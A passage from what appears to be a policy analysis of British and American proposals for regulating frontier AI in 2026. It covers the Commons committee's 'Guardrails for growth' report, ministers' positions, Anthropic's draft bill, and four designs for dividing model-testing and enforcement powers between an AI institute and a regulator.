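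British ministers have a related fear that companies might keep their models out of the country. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to submit models for independent testing. He said that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, and that no country could pass one alone. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain set up a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, countered that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

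The risk Reynolds described depends on what the law requires. Lending a model to government testers burdens a developer much less than redesigning it or delaying its release by months. The EU has enforced broader duties since August, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has refused to answer its questions. But four months is a short trial, and companies have more to lose by leaving the EU, which is a larger market.

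Reynolds's public statement may itself weaken voluntary testing, if companies cooperate partly to avoid compulsion.

### The Commons report and the government's plans

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, five weeks after it opened an inquiry with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then answered questions, followed by the institute and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

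The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework. Grouping them by the power each would need shows how few involve testing:

| What could fill the gap | Gaps |
|---|---|
| Political decisions | Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds |
| Rights to information | Access to models; independent checks on safety claims; compulsory incident reporting |
| Power over developers' conduct | Controls on training, containment and internal use; safety evidence before release; power to restrict or halt deployment; safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
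| Courts and employment law | Liability and redress; protection for whistleblowers |

The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release or that developers will disclose incidents. It also does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. A right to see models would address only the first of these problems.

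The committee also wanted the government, informed by research institutions and accountable to Parliament, to decide how much risk was acceptable. The institute's testers could measure how much a model helps an attacker without having to decide how much help is acceptable.

The committee suggested combining targeted rules, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It left the government to explain how these would fit together. That is a substantial task, because a broad duty to prevent harm could make some of the targeted rules unnecessary or leave companies unsure which standard applies.

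Ministers had already announced a narrower set of measures. Narayan had said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported. He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer, replied that this was an overstatement, because a developer who uses unlicensed material usually risks a lawsuit rather than a criminal charge. Copyright law also does little about models that companies have already trained abroad.

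By 12 October, Narayan was promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. Britain's position on AI is the reverse, as it has more than 100 technical specialists but no frontier AI law to enforce.

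The government planned a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It would also examine how organisations could identify and report near misses, and would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The bill covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities, along with data centres and companies that manage computer systems for others. The Prime Minister's Office said they would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Those duties fall mainly on organisations that might be attacked, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

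On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Smith is right, the amendment could give ministers much of the access power that Reynolds has since opposed. Much of its effect will depend on the regulations, so it could still turn out to be a narrow power to investigate incidents.

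A formal reply to the committee would normally come within two months, by mid-January 2027. The nearest thing so far is an exchange on 30 November between Byrne and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification and using AI for good. He said the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne welcomed the principles as similar to his committee's, but asked whether the companies would accept them. He noted that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that the companies themselves had told him intervention was needed, but he did not commit the government to a law requiring it.

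### American proposals

The US government has already used export controls to stop a frontier model, so the proposals in Washington are partly about who should make that decision and how. The bill that would put the American institute into law would give it a firmer legal basis but no power over developers. The broader draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would do the same while limiting many state AI laws. If the draft overrode the California and New York laws without replacing their reporting duties, officials could have less information than they do now.

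Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording because it was "not precise enough".

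A court hearing would have been better than the way the government handled Fable in June, because officials would have had to explain the danger to a judge and let Anthropic challenge their evidence. Going to court need not take too long, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

Proving that a catastrophe is imminent would be much harder. Tests can show that a model can help with an attack, but seldom that somebody is about to use it for one. A company could therefore win in court even if most experts considered its model reckless to release. A developer free to hire any evaluator might also choose the most lenient. The American institute's testers could be useful witnesses against the company, but only if they had seen the model before the hearing.

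### Four ways to assign the powers

A useful way to compare designs is to suppose that the institute finds a serious danger in an unreleased model and the developer disagrees.

#### Access power only

Under the most limited design, the institute could demand the model and the company's records, tell ministers about the danger and publish a warning. The developer could still release the model. The accident boards work much like this, and recipients carry out most of their recommendations. The law would be fairly simple to write, and testers would not have to decide what a company may sell.

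This design still needs a penalty for refusing access, which a court could impose. The law would also have to specify what counts as access. Testers sometimes get versions without safeguards now, but a company could meet a vague legal duty by giving them less, such as the ordinary product a day before release. The Tony Blair Institute's paper sensibly recommended leaving such technical details out of the main statute so that officials could update them.

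The power to access models works poorly when a warning comes too late or the company ignores it, because Britain has no regulator of frontier models that could then step in. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

#### A separate regulator

If the regulator were a separate body, the institute would pass its finding to officials who could delay or restrict the release. The institute could also criticise the regulator for ignoring a warning. Congress moved the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation partly to allow this kind of criticism.

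It is hard to decide what the AI institute may share with the regulator. Companies will treat the institute as part of the regulator if it passes on everything. If it passes on nothing, the regulator needs its own testers, and few people have the skills. The Tony Blair Institute ran into this problem in its paper. It wanted the AI institute to stay out of enforcement to preserve trust, but also to share information that would help other regulators hold developers to their safety commitments.

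A partial solution would be to tell developers in advance which findings the institute must report, such as a severe danger that the company refuses to address. Research discussions and minor flaws could stay confidential. The regulator would need its own right to demand evidence, so that a company could not hide a problem by mentioning it to the institute first. The regulator would also need enough specialists to understand that evidence. The 2024 paper noted that the government had allocated £10 million to develop AI skills in existing regulators, compared with £400 million for the institute until the end of the decade.

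#### One combined body

A combined body could act on its findings without first explaining them to another agency, which matters if the danger is urgent. It would also need only one team of specialists, an advantage if talent is scarce. The EU's AI Office and Britain's fertility regulator both combine expertise with enforcement.

Companies would have more reason to withhold awkward research results from a body that also licensed their models, and more to gain by influencing it. Its staff might also hesitate to publish evidence of a danger they had missed when approving a model. ControlAI's proposed separate board would partly separate the testers from the people who decide whether to shut a model down, though both groups would still belong to the same organisation. Licensing could also crowd out research, because late approvals would bring complaints and late research would not.

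Giving testing and enforcement to the same body is the riskiest design to adopt quickly in Britain. The institute has experience of testing models, but not of drafting orders, hearing appeals or defending fines in court. If companies became more guarded, the government could lose some of its best technical information before the new regulator was ready to use its powers.

#### Powers added by a trigger clause

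A legislature could also start with any of the weaker designs and write stronger powers into the same law, to take effect later. The EU used a fixed date, but an event could trigger the powers instead. For example, if a company refused to submit a model, the institute could gain a legal right to demand it. Companies would then know in advance what refusing would lead to, and ministers would not have to find parliamentary time during a dispute.

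In the case of the disputed model, the institute's finding of severe danger could trigger the new powers. But the institute would then be deciding whether some part of the government gained those powers, and a company would have a strong reason to contest the finding. Independent experts could confirm it first, though this would cause some delay. A reported incident would be a poor trigger on its own, because developers could avoid it by not reporting incidents.

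Refusal of access is easier to verify, but a company may refuse for reasons outside its control. In September 2026, such a clause might have forced Anthropic to choose between a British legal demand and a White House request. Parliament could allow an exception for orders from a foreign government, but the White House request was informal, and an exception broad enough to cover informal requests would be easy to abuse.
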